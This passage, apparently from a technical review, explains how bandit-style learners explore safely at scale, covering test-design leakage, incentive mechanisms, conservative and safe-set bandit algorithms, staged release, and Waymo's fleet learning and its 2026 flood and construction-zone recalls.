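Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, looked for this kind of leakage in a recommendation service with millions of users. The service had assigned whole countries to either its old algorithm or a new one that promoted recently published content. People in some countries with the old algorithm began to engage more with recent content, even though the service had not changed that algorithm. The increase was larger where people's tastes overlapped more with those in countries that had the new algorithm. The likely reason is that both algorithms trained on the same data, so the old one learned which recent items were good from people using the new one.

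This is a correlation across countries, based on comparing engagement before and during the test. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not rigorous proof. Countries with similar tastes might have moved towards recent content together for some other reason. But overlap made almost no difference among the countries with the new algorithm, which is easier to explain if the data leaked.

Countries act as natural clusters, meaning groups of users who tend to engage with similar content. Brennan and colleagues compare the assignment of whole clusters with three other designs. In their model, an algorithm's effect depends partly on how well it uses data and partly on how useful the data it collects are. For example, suppose a new algorithm earns 2 points more per user than the old one when both have the same data, but its own data are worth only 2 points per user, compared with 5 for the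 old one's. If everyone switched, each user would lose 1 point. The table shows what each design would report if half the users got each algorithm and 80 percent of what an algorithm learned about a user came from that user's own cluster:

| Design | Reported effect (true effect: −1) | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Split users at random and share all data | +2.0 | The difference in the value of the data |
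| Assign whole clusters of users | −0.4 | Precision, because there are fewer units to compare |
| Split users at random and train each algorithm only on its own group's data | +0.5 | Half of each algorithm's training data |
| Split both users and items | +0.5, if a smaller catalogue hurts both equally | Half of the training data and half of the catalogue |

In this example, only the clusters give the right sign. Separating the data gives the wrong sign because half of the old algorithm's data are worth only 2.5 points, so the test shows only half of its advantage.

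Brennan and colleagues ranked the designs differently, based on simulations. They simulated 100 users as 1,000 items came out ten at a time, and compared four algorithms that ranged from random choice to perfect knowledge of each user's tastes. The ordinary test sometimes overstated by nearly a factor of ten how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations. All three alternatives reduced this error. Splitting both users and items, as Su and colleagues did for short videos, reduced it most, and clustering reduced it least. But clustering avoided the new errors in the opposite direction that the other two designs created by taking away data or items. The best design therefore depends on how separate the clusters are and how much worse each algorithm performs with less data or fewer items.

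The error was often largest when few users had the new algorithm. Pinterest found that a small exploring group has little effect on everyone else's recommendations. The larger group does affect the small group's recommendations, because an algorithm with 1 percent of the users and access to all the data trains almost entirely on data the other algorithm collected.

### Collaboration without orders or payments

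Separate organisations cannot simply order one another to explore. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, give the example of hospitals that pool their trial data, each of which would prefer to rely on the others' experiments. AI agents that work for different users face the same temptation. Barnea and colleagues propose a mechanism called CAOS, which uses access to information as the only reward. The group agrees on a learning algorithm, and each round works as follows:

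1. Each member calculates what it can expect from staying in the group and from continuing alone. If staying is no better, it leaves permanently.
2. The remaining members take the actions that the algorithm prescribes and tell one another which actions they took.
3. They share their results, but only with members that took the prescribed action.
4. They pass on every result they have received, so that everyone ends the round with the same data.

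Members check actions before sharing results because otherwise one of them could take the action that looked best, collect the results of everyone else's exploration, and leave. The last step prevents a member from influencing who stays by giving different data to different partners. Barnea and colleagues prove that no member can do better by breaking the rules as long as the others follow them.

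If the group uses UCB, each member's regret is at most of the order of

K × ln T / (m × Δ) + K

where K is the number of options, T the number of rounds, m the number of members and Δ the gap between the best option and each of the others. With 10 options, 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.1, a hospital alone faces a bound of about 930 points, and each of 20 hospitals in a group faces about 56. These figures leave out constants, but the saving is nearly as large as if the hospitals had no interests of their own.

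The extra K arises because this version of UCB assigns the same action to every member in each round, so every hospital has to try every option. Dividing the options among the members avoids this duplication but can leave some worse off than others. Suppose ten hospitals would each lose 100 points alone. In a group, one of them, chosen at random, would lose 200 and the others 22 each. The average loss would be about 40, but the hospital facing the loss of 200 would leave as soon as it learned its role. The algorithm would then pick another, which would also leave, and the group would dissolve. CAOS can still support methods that divide the options, but its guarantee is weaker. A member's regret may be as high as if it had received the worst assignment in every round.

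CAOS requires members to face the same problem, start from the same prior and be able to verify one another's actions and results. A navigation company could probably produce a signed record of a car's route and travel time, but a hospital would find it much harder to prove to another hospital that a patient had recovered. Barnea and colleagues list learning without verified results as an open problem.

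### Persuading people to try something new

Users can also refuse to explore. A navigation app can suggest an untested route, but the driver decides whether to take it. Kremer, Mansour and Perry report in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (2014) that a co-founder of the navigation app Waze acknowledged that the app sometimes recommends a route precisely because it has no information about that route. If the app does this too often, drivers will stop trusting it.

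Kremer and colleagues asked how much exploration a service can get from people who care only about their own result. In their example, users arrive one at a time and choose between two options, each with a fixed but unknown reward. The first option's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 5, and the second's anywhere between −5 and 5. The expected rewards are therefore 2 and 0, so the first user takes the first option.

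If the service publishes that user's result, the next user will try the second option only if the result was below 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise nobody ever tries it. Suppose instead that the service keeps the result private and recommends the second option whenever the result was below 1. A second user who gets this recommendation can conclude only that the first option's reward lies between −1 and 1. The average is then 0, the same as for the second option, so the user has no reason to refuse. The chance of exploration doubles to one in three.

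The service can ask the third user to accept a larger expected loss. A recommendation to take the second option may mean that the service has tested it and found it better, or that this user would be the first to test it. The possible benefit in the first case makes up for the expected loss in the other, so the service can continue this way until users have tried both options. Everyone after that gets the better one. Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of users who may have to explore stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the total number of users. The average loss per user, compared with a service that could give orders, therefore falls in inverse proportion to the number of users.

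This result depends on the strong assumptions that each person acts only once, understands the service's policy and cannot see earlier results. The first option must also have some chance of turning out worse than the second option's average, or no policy will persuade anyone to try the second. Kremer and colleagues extend the approach to random rewards, but it doesn't suit regular users, who build up their own experience. The approach also depends on withholding information that some users would want. A second user who knew that the first result was 0.9, for example, would refuse the recommendation. Withholding that result may be acceptable for a film, but for a treatment it would undermine the patient's consent.

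### When one group's data affect another

Exploration can also shift losses from one group of users to another. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018), Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues show this with an example about driving directions. Drivers cross a river by one of two bridges, and 95 percent of them can reach only the top bridge. Of the remaining 5 percent, one in twenty can use either bridge and the rest can reach only the bottom one. The directions app uses LinUCB, a version of the UCB rule for linear contextual bandits.

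If the app serves everyone, it soon has far more data about the top bridge, so it sends the drivers who can choose over the bottom one to learn more about it. If it serves only the minority, it has more data about the bottom bridge and sends the drivers who can choose over the top one. When the top bridge is slightly faster, the majority's presence makes the minority worse off: the minority's total regret grows with the square root of the number of drivers, whereas without the majority it would stay below a constant. When the bottom bridge is slightly faster, the majority's presence helps the minority by the same amount. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do well in both cases, because the bridges' speeds are too close to tell which is faster in the time available.

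The loss in this example is tiny. In the proof, the gap between the bridges is 1 divided by the square root of the number of drivers, or 0.001 for a million drivers. Only 2,500 of them have a choice, so together they can lose at most 2.5 points. A much larger gap would do more harm per trip, but the app would detect it sooner. The example proves that more data from one group can hurt another, but it gives no reason to expect serious harm in practice.

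The same paper gives conditions under which the problem nearly disappears. If rewards depend linearly on the features of each option, and those features vary a little at random from one user to the next, a greedy algorithm that updates in small batches does almost as well as any other, and the minority's regret is close to the lowest achievable with or without the majority's data. Users don't have to accept an option that looks worse for the sake of later users, so they have no reason to refuse. But the guarantee is an average over possible environments, and it does not cover the bridges as described, where every driver who can choose faces the same two options.

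## What does safe exploration cost, and how does the cost grow with the number of learners?

Regret is a sum, so it does not distinguish many small losses from a few severe ones. Total regret is 1,000 if a million users each lose 0.001 points, or if one user loses 1,000 points and nobody else loses anything. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) points out that a standard UCB method's regret per round can shrink towards zero without any restriction on what the method tries along the way.

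Regret also covers only what the designers include in the reward. In *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, Kanrar, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drug trials, each with 200 participants who received a placebo or a low, medium or high dose. In one scenario, the high dose worked best on average but was the least safe, with an average safety score of 1.4, compared with 1.9 for the medium dose and 2.0 for the placebo. Thompson sampling that optimised only for efficacy had the lowest efficacy regret but more safety regret than random allocation, because it favoured the high dose in most trials. Average safety scores were 0.6 points lower with the high dose than with the placebo, and 0.18 points lower with random allocation.

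Kanrar and colleagues' remedy uses two Thompson samplers, one for efficacy and one for safety, and picks the dose with the highest weighted sum of the two draws. Suppose the weights are equal, and the draws for efficacy and safety are 3.0 and 1.2 for the high dose and 2.6 and 1.9 for the medium dose. The averages are 2.10 and 2.25, so the participant is more likely to get the medium dose. This method had the lowest safety regret and was the best at identifying the most effective dose, but it had higher efficacy regret than the efficacy-only sampler. It sets no limit on harm, because a large enough gain in efficacy can outweigh any loss of safety.

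A strict limit, by contrast, can prevent learning. A hospital that never gives a drug until its own data prove the drug safe will never collect those data. Safety requirements handle this problem in different ways and have different costs.

### A floor under total reward

The mildest common requirement compares the learner's total reward with that of a baseline policy, the existing and trusted way of acting. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants to try new content on its website but cannot afford to fall more than 10 percent below its usual revenue at any time. After every round t, it needs

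total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

where μ₀ is the baseline's average reward and α is the share the company can afford to lose, here 0.1. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) applies the same kind of floor when the baseline's choice depends on the context.

The amount by which the total exceeds the floor is the exploration budget. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, spends it as follows:

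1. Find the option with the highest upper confidence bound.
2. Calculate the lowest budget that the data plausibly allow if the learner takes that option.
3. If this figure is zero or more, take the option.
4. Otherwise use the baseline, which adds α × μ₀ to the budget.

Suppose the old page earns 0.5 points per visitor, and each visitor who sees it adds 0.05 to the budget. A new page with no data might earn nothing, which would take 0.45 out of the budget. The company therefore shows the old page to the first nine visitors and can try a new one on the tenth. If the new page does well, its lower bound rises and further trials use less of the budget.

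With A alternatives and N decisions, ordinary UCB has a worst-case regret of about √(A × N), and the floor adds about A/(α × μ₀). A simpler method uses only the baseline until the budget could cover any later loss, and then explores freely. For 10 alternatives, a baseline of 0.5 and a million decisions, the orders of magnitude are:

| Loss allowed (α) | Regret without a floor | Extra regret of Conservative UCB | Total regret if the whole budget comes first |
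|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,200 | 200 | 63,000 |
| 1% | 3,200 | 2,000 | 630,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,200 | 20,000 | never starts exploring |

Wu and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than Conservative UCB in the worst case, even if the floor has to hold only in the last round. In their simulations with α at 10 percent, Conservative UCB eventually did almost as well as ordinary UCB.

The extra regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions, so a group of learners that shares its data and its budget incurs it roughly once in total. In the first row of the table, it is 0.2 points per user for 1,000 users, compared with about 200 points per user if each user's learner had to build a budget alone.

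That saving depends on the learners checking the budget one at a time. If 1,000 of them check it at the same moment, when it holds 0.45 points and has room for one trial, they will all go ahead and may lose 450 points in total. Making up the shortfall would take about 9,000 baseline decisions. To prevent this, a central program has to subtract each trial's possible loss from the budget when the trial starts, much as Pinterest counts an impression before it knows whether the user liked the item.

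A company with savings may not want to wait for a budget to build up. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) adds a fixed reserve, the amount by which the total may fall below the floor. A reserve of 45 points would let the website try new pages on 100 visitors at once. The paper's guarantee covers expected reward, so an unlucky run can still take actual revenue below the floor.

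The budget is less reliable when actions have after-effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that going back to the baseline may not rebuild the budget straight away. For instance, a customer annoyed by experimental emails does not become as valuable as they were as soon as the company returns to its old emails. A learner can also satisfy a rule about long-run average reward and still do badly for a long time.

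A learner can stay above the floor and still cause harm, as long as its earlier gains offset the loss. That is reasonable for revenue, but a hospital cannot offset one patient's injury against other patients' good results.

### Staying inside a safe set

Sui and colleagues' algorithm, SafeOpt, instead requires every single action to score above a threshold. It needs at least one action that is safe from the start, and a limit on how fast the score can change between similar actions. In each round, it does the following:

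1. Calculate an upper and a lower bound on the score of every action.
2. Add to the safe set any action so similar to a safe one that even the fastest possible change would keep its score above the threshold.
3. Within the safe set, list the actions that could be the best and those whose results could prove further actions safe.
4. Try the action on this list with the widest gap between its bounds.

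Suppose a therapy's score must stay at 50 or above, a 10 mg dose scores at least 80, and the score changes by at most 5 points per milligram. Doses up to 16 mg are then safe. If tests show that 16 mg scores at least 65, the safe set extends to 19 mg.

Testing the edge of the safe set matters even when the actions there look unpromising. In simulations, a simpler method that applied the UCB rule within the safe set sometimes got stuck because it ignored low-scoring actions that would have led to better ones.

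SafeOpt can still miss the best action. If 22 mg scores 40 and 34 mg scores 95, but the doses in between are unsafe, SafeOpt never reaches 34 mg. Sui and colleagues show that no safe algorithm is guaranteed to find the best action overall, so they guarantee only that SafeOpt gets close to the best action reachable by safe steps.

Unlike the extra regret of Conservative UCB, this loss continues for as long as the programme runs. If the best reachable dose scores 80, every patient loses 15 points. Adding patients narrows the bounds but does not close the gap, so the loss per patient stays the same and the total grows with the number of patients. More learners help only if one of them starts on the other side, such as a hospital that already has good evidence for 34 mg.

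Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal injuries. SafeOpt rarely chose unsafe actions, while the standard UCB method soon did. SafeOpt also explored a large part of what it could safely reach. Both tests replayed existing data, so they provide little evidence of how well the smoothness assumption would hold with live patients.

Gaps are not a problem if reward and risk both depend linearly on an action's features, because trying one action then gives information about all the others. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) use this in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*. Their learner first picks actions at random from a small region known to be safe, then applies a UCB rule to the actions that are safe under every plausible estimate. If the best action lies inside the safety limit by a margin the learner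 knows, regret grows with about √N, as it would without a limit. If the best action lies exactly on the limit, the bound on regret grows with N^(2/3). For a million decisions, N^(2/3) is 10,000, while √N is 1,000. The best action is likely to lie on the limit when a larger amount is both better and riskier, as with many drugs.

In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2019) obtain regret of about √N without assuming a margin. In their problem, the reward itself must stay above the threshold, so the action with the highest reward is also the safest.

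The random phase works only if the starting set is large enough to learn from. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) compared a two-phase method with two SafeOpt-type algorithms. The two-phase method did better when the starting set was large but poorly when it was small. In *The Safety-Privacy Tradeoff in Linear Bandits* (2025), a central coordinator runs the random phase for many users at once, picking a random safe action for each. Users then try different actions, which avoids some of the duplication that UCB causes in large groups.

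### Limiting the realised cost

All these rules limit expected results, but a patient with an unusually strong reaction can suffer serious harm from a dose that is safe on average. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) limit the cost that each patient actually experiences. They assume that a larger dose raises both the average toxicity and its variability. A dose is acceptable if

g × [c + κ × √(2 ln(1/δ))] ≤ τ

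where g is the strength of the dose's effect on a scale from 0 to 1, c is the patient's expected toxicity at full strength, κ measures how much reactions vary, τ is the limit and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it.

For each patient, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate from earlier patients how benefit and toxicity depend on a patient's features.
2. Assume the highest benefit and the highest toxicity that the data plausibly allow.
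3. Find the largest dose that satisfies the formula at that toxicity.
4. Give this dose if the assumed benefit is positive, and no drug otherwise.
5. Record the results for use with later patients.

For example, suppose c = 1, κ = 0.5 and τ = 1. A rule that limits expected toxicity would allow the full dose, and about half of patients would exceed the limit if reactions vary symmetrically. With δ = 1 percent, the formula allows only 40 percent of the full effect.

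In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the realised-cost method exceeded the limit in 0.02 percent of rounds, or about 2 per run. A method that limited only the expected cost exceeded it in 13 to 24 percent of rounds, depending on the limit. Dragazis and Pacchiano also measured their method's regret on data from ageing batteries, with current as the dose and temperature as the cost, but they have not tested it on patients.

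With d features, the regret bound is about d × √N, the usual rate for linear bandits. The safety limit appears to add little regret when the algorithm is measured against an ideal learner that has full information and is subject to the same limit. This measure leaves out the benefit that patients lose when the dose falls from 100 to 40 percent of its full effect.

### One in 10,000, ten thousand times

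A small risk per episode can still produce a large risk for a group. If each exploratory episode causes serious harm with a probability of 1 in 10,000, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one serious harm in 10,000 episodes is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

If each episode has a 1 in 10,000 risk of harm, at least one harm is almost certain over 100,000 episodes, and the expected number is ten. Keeping the chance of any harm over 10,000 episodes to 1 percent requires a risk of about one in a million per episode.

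The realised-cost formula shows how much such a reduction would lower the effect permitted for each patient. In the example above, a 1 percent chance of exceeding the limit allowed 40 percent of the full effect. To keep the chance that any patient in a group of 10,000 exceeds the limit at 1 percent, δ has to fall to one in a million, and the permitted effect falls to 28 percent. For a million patients, it falls to 25 percent. The permitted effect falls slowly as the group grows because the formula assumes that reactions become rare very quickly as they become more extreme. If extreme reactions are more common than the formula assumes, the doses would have to be much smaller.

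The 63 percent figure also depends on the episodes being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the shared model contains an error that harms everybody:

| For 10,000 episodes | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that anyone suffers harm | 63% | 0.01% |
| Expected number harmed | 1 | 1 |
| Average number harmed if anything goes wrong | 1.6 | 10,000 |
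| Chance that ten or more suffer harm | about 1 in 9 million | 0.01% |

A shared error doesn't change the expected number of injuries, but it replaces a likely single injury with a small chance of many at once. Learners that run on one model and pool their data are closer to sharing errors than to making them independently. If their bounds are wrong, they all classify the same dangerous action as safe, just as one software fault can lead to the recall of a whole fleet. Different random seeds help little if all the learners choose from the same mistaken safe set.

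However, pooling data makes the confidence bounds more accurate. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Linear Bandits with Safety Constraints*, Amani and Thrampoulidis (2020) require every learner to stay within a linear safety limit in every round, while learners share data with their neighbours in a network. Each learner needs wider bounds in a larger group, because one failure anywhere breaks the guarantee. With 10 features, 1,000 rounds and a 1 percent chance of failure, going from one learner to 1,000 widens the bounds by about 55 percent. But a thousand times as much data, if it is varied enough, narrows them by a factor of about 32, so they end up about a twentieth as wide as a single learner's. Total regret grows at the same rate as without the safety limit. Before any data arrive, only the widening applies, so a large group has to start more cautiously than a single learner.

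### Protecting the average user or every user

A limit on the average result for all users is easier to satisfy than a limit for each user. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) studies a network whose members all take the same action in each round but get different results. Their average result must reach a set fraction of the baseline. Averaging over K members reduces the noise by a factor of √K, so a large network can soon identify which actions meet this requirement.

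The rule can still let a recommendation service severely disappoint a user, although Afsharrad and colleagues present it as a way to prevent this. Suppose the baseline gives every user 0.5 points and the rule allows a loss of 10 percent. A new action that gives nine users 0.55 points each and the tenth user nothing has an average of 0.495, which is above the floor of 0.45. The rule allows the network to repeat this action in every round, even though the tenth user gets nothing each time.

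A shared budget can have the same effect. If 10,000 people each use a service once, a 10 percent budget for the whole group allows 1,000 of them to get something worthless. With a separate budget for each person, nobody could try anything new before their tenth visit, so people who come only once, including patients who need a treatment only once, would never explore.

Protecting each user is easier if the learner already knows how users differ. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of farmers who test new growing methods. One cares most about a stable yield and another about saving water. The program knows these preferences, and the farms share the same unknown relationship between methods and results, so one farm's data help to predict how satisfied every farmer will be. The safety requirement is that each farmer's expected reward in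 every round is at least a set fraction of the baseline reward. The expected number of violations is on the order of the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 20 features, it would be on the order of 20, whether there were a hundred farmers or a hundred thousand. If the farmers' preferences were also unknown, each farm would need its own trials.

When users have separate baselines, a program can start with small departures from each one. *Distributed Multi-Task Learning for Stochastic Bandits with Context Distribution and Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) mixes each learner's baseline with a little random exploration until it has enough data for bolder choices. Afsharrad and colleagues do the same for their network. With an allowed loss of 10 percent, a baseline of 0.5 and a limit of 1 on the size of the unknown parameters, their formula makes the random part about 3 percent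 of the mix. This method suits a quantity that can change slightly, such as a dose or a price, but not a choice between two different operations, which has no halfway point.

When a program cannot blend two actions, it can choose between them at random. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) requires safety in every round and every context, and allows exploration by randomly mixing new actions with a safe baseline. Suppose the standard treatment has a 2 percent risk of harm, the limit is 5 percent, and a new drug might harm everyone who takes it. The program can then give each patient the new drug with a probability of about 3 percent. Before the draw, no patient's expected risk exceeds the limit. But among 10,000 patients, about 300 will get the new drug. Their risk may be far higher than 5 percent, so a few patients can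 bear most of the risk even though the limit applies to each patient.

### Keeping the baseline's safety when results are late

Safety checks are less reliable when many results are still on their way. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Prudent-Banker*, call the unseen losses a "hidden debt". A new action may look harmless only because its worst results take longest to arrive. Their algorithm controls how many decisions go to an exploring learner while the baseline handles the rest:

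1. Start by giving the learner a tiny share of the decisions.
2. As results arrive, estimate how much better the learner's choices are than the baseline's.
3. If the estimated advantage exceeds a threshold that allows for the missing results, double the learner's share and restart it.
4. If the delays turn out longer than assumed, double the assumed total delay and go back to a small share.

The gains from each phase offset the risk in the next. In expectation, the first three successful phases gain at least 1, 2 and 4 points over the baseline. The fourth can lose at most 8, so the total loss relative to the baseline is no more than 1. Each return to step 4 starts the count again, but this happens only about log D times, where D is the sum of all the delays, measured in decisions.

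This protection has a price. If the baseline tries every option with a probability of at least q, worst-case regret is on the order of

√(N/q) + √(D/q)

Suppose there are a million decisions, each result arrives 100 decisions late, and q is 1 percent. The worst-case regret is about 110,000 points, ten times what it would be without the factor 1/√q. The loss compared with the baseline is only about 18 points, again ignoring constants. Hu and colleagues prove that any method with such a small loss compared with the baseline must have worst-case regret of about this size.

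With ten times as many users, D grows a hundredfold and √D tenfold, so the loss per user from delay again does not fall as the service grows.

The method needs a baseline that sometimes tries every action, which limits where it is useful. Tor Lattimore proved earlier that, without this condition, a learner with almost no loss against one fixed action can do very badly against the others, because it hardly ever tries them. A video service can easily show each type of video now and then, but a hospital's standard practice does not include occasional doses of every available drug, and if it did, it would not be safe in SafeOpt's sense.

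In simulations with 100 options and 50,000 decisions, Prudent-Banker's loss against the baseline stayed small with no delay, moderate delays and some very long delays. The learner's share rose to 100 percent and stayed there when there was no delay, but repeatedly fell back until new evidence arrived when there were delays. Conservative UCB came slightly closer to the best option, but only because the experimenters had made that option its default.

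### Releasing in stages

Prudent-Banker's growing share resembles staged release, in which an organisation tries a new action on a small group, waits for the results and then enlarges the group. A related safeguard, a cap on concurrent exposure, limits how many people can be on trial at once while their results are unknown. Wu and colleagues warn that the common practice of testing on a small share of traffic, such as 10 percent, can take too long if the options are nearly equal.

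A cap reduces risk but lengthens the wait for results. The service that exposed 7,000 people in the week before its first result arrived would expose only 500 in that time under a cap of 500, but it would then get at most 500 results a week. If it needed 5,000 results, it would wait ten weeks instead of 12 days.

Staged release is faster because the groups grow. Suppose a service with a million users starts with 100 people and multiplies the group by ten each week. It reaches everyone after four weeks. If the new action harms everybody who gets it, the harm stops at the first 100 people. Because the first group is a fixed number of people, this limit stays the same however large the service becomes. A first stage of 1 percent would expose 10,000 people in this service and 5 million in one with 500 million users.

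If the action is good and would bring each user 0.1 points a week, waiting through the four-week release loses about 390,000 points, or 0.39 per user. A service with 10,000 users needs only two weeks and loses 0.19 per user, so the loss per user roughly doubles when the number of users grows a hundredfold. Small first stages add little regret by themselves, since the five-batch schedule based on Gao and colleagues' work starts with only about 1,250 of a million decisions. The larger loss comes from calendar time, because every stage has to wait for its slowest important results.

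Staged releases also detect rare harms poorly. If an action seriously harms 3 percent of people, there is still about a 5 percent chance that no one in a first group of 100 would be harmed. To rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, about 30,000 people would have to receive the action without any harm. At that risk, a release that goes from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000 people would probably pass its first two stages, and if it then reached all million users, about 100 would be harmed. Stopping the release protects people who have not yet received the action, and a trial with patients can return to the standard treatment, but neither reverses injuries that have already happened.

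## What do vehicle fleets learn together, and where do they explore?

In *Society of Agents* (2022), Chen and colleagues listed teams of autonomous vehicles as a use of concurrent learning that existed only as a concept. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now does part of this. It has more than 4,000 driverless cars and uses the records from each to improve the software for all of them. Coordinated exploration is still missing. Waymo's published accounts describe trial and error in simulation, but not cars trying uncertain manoeuvres on public roads to see what happens.

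### Logs, simulators and streets

"Fleet learning" can mean three different things, and the people at risk differ in each:

| Activity | What the cars do | Who bears a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from fleet data | Drive as well as they can while the company trains on the records | Passengers and other road users, as in any driving |
| Exploring in simulation or on a closed track | Try actions whose results are uncertain | Nobody in simulation, staff on a track |
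| Exploring on public roads | Try such actions among other traffic | Passengers and people who never agreed to take part |

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the first two as an outer and an inner loop. In the inner loop, the driving software acts in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, and a crash costs only computing time. The outer loop starts on the road:

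1. The cars drive without a human, and a program called the Critic searches their records for poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives for those situations and trains the software on them.
3. The simulator tests the new version, and the Critic checks that the problems have gone.
4. Waymo releases the version once its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

On the road, the cars therefore exploit what they have already learned. Their data still vary because passengers want to go to different places, and Woo and colleagues relied on the same effect for their greedy learners. Waymo used to train mainly on records of human driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. Waymo considers this driverless experience irreplaceable, which fits the finding of Lin and colleagues that networks learn best from the consequences of their own choices.

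Records cannot show what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Suppose a Waymo car gives way to a van, and Waymo wants to know whether the car could safely have gone first. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that replaying the record is not enough, because the recorded van carries on as before even if the simulated car is in front of it. A "closed-loop" simulator makes the van react, so the software can try going first and learn from the outcome. But the outcome is reliable only if the simulator models van drivers accurately. If simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones, the software will learn to push in front of other vehicles.

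Outsiders can't easily judge how closely simulators match real traffic. The Canadian company Waabi reports a realism score of 99.7 percent for its simulator, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). The score reflects how closely the software's driving in simulation matches its driving on the road. Other companies don't publish comparable figures, although Waymo says its internal benchmarks show the highest realism so far. An average like this is also weak evidence of how well a simulator reproduces dangerous situations, because they are so rare that it could get most of them wrong and still score well.

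Companies test vehicles on closed tracks and public roads between simulation and commercial service. Waymo says it validates its system on closed courses. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, gives more than 9 million test miles on public roads in the year to November 2025 for all companies with testing permits. That total excludes simulation, closed courses, private roads, tests in other states and commercial service. Many of the test cars had a safety driver who could take over when the technology failed. This testing is probably the closest the industry comes to exploring on public roads, though the safety driver makes it quite different from a bandit algorithm, which tries an action and waits for the result.

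In California, the regulator controls some of the stages in the staged release of autonomous vehicles. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company has to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to run a commercial service. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department can also restrict a fleet's size, its speed, where it drives and in what weather.

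Learning across the fleet is slower than in the theory, where each result updates every learner at once. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists "safety-relevant software updates" among the changes that must pass the same kind of review as the original launch, with twelve acceptance criteria. Waymo deliberately learns in batches this way because a bad update can kill someone.

Opening a service on a new type of road has uncertain results, even if its purpose is to carry passengers. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Before the launch, a Waymo engineering director noted that crashes are more severe on freeways and that construction and police activity there can differ from those on city streets, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Construction and police activity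 both later caused problems.

### One fault in every car

All of Waymo's cars run the same policy, apart from differences between hardware generations and software releases. If the policy handles a situation badly, every car will too. Recalls are therefore a good record of what a shared policy does. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that manufacturers in the United States have to file a recall for any safety defect, even one they have already fixed. Waymo owns its cars and updates their software remotely, so no customer has to take one to a garage.

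On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water and slowed down, but still drove into it. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the company restricted its whole fleet the same day, so that the cars no longer drove at times and in places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall of all 3,791 vehicles with the same system.

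Because all 3,791 cars shared a policy, one car's mistake meant that any of them might do the same, but it also led to a correction that changed the whole fleet's behaviour within a day. If people had been driving, the others would have learned very little from one person's accident.

Waymo could act so fast because it used maps and weather rules to change where the cars went, without changing how they drove. When it filed the recall on May 6, it was still developing the final remedy. Such a restriction works like a return to a baseline policy. It reduces service somewhat, but it keeps the cars away from the danger and gives engineers time to test a permanent fix.

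Two months before the flood, Waymo (2026) had presented a simulator that could generate events its fleet had never seen, including a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The presentation did not show which floods the driving software had been trained or tested in. The San Antonio car detected the hazard but slowed down when it should have stopped. A simulator helps with that error only if somebody tests the right combination of water, speed and road.

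### The freeway recalls

The next failures came in clusters. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in which Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. One happened in Phoenix on April 11, and five more on April 19, when cars passed signs for closed ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

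Twelve of the 13 events fell on two days. Independent errors by thousands of drivers would be unlikely to cluster like this, but identical cars meeting the same roadworks can easily do so. The five cars in Phoenix and the seven in the Bay Area therefore provide closer to two independent pieces of evidence than twelve about how often the software fails. If the cars arrived some time apart, a warning from the first could have kept the others out, so faster sharing might have prevented more of these events than better driving by any single car.

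The filing says this happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo's cars have a separate program that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, but such a check can enforce a lane closure only when the car recognises that the lane is closed.

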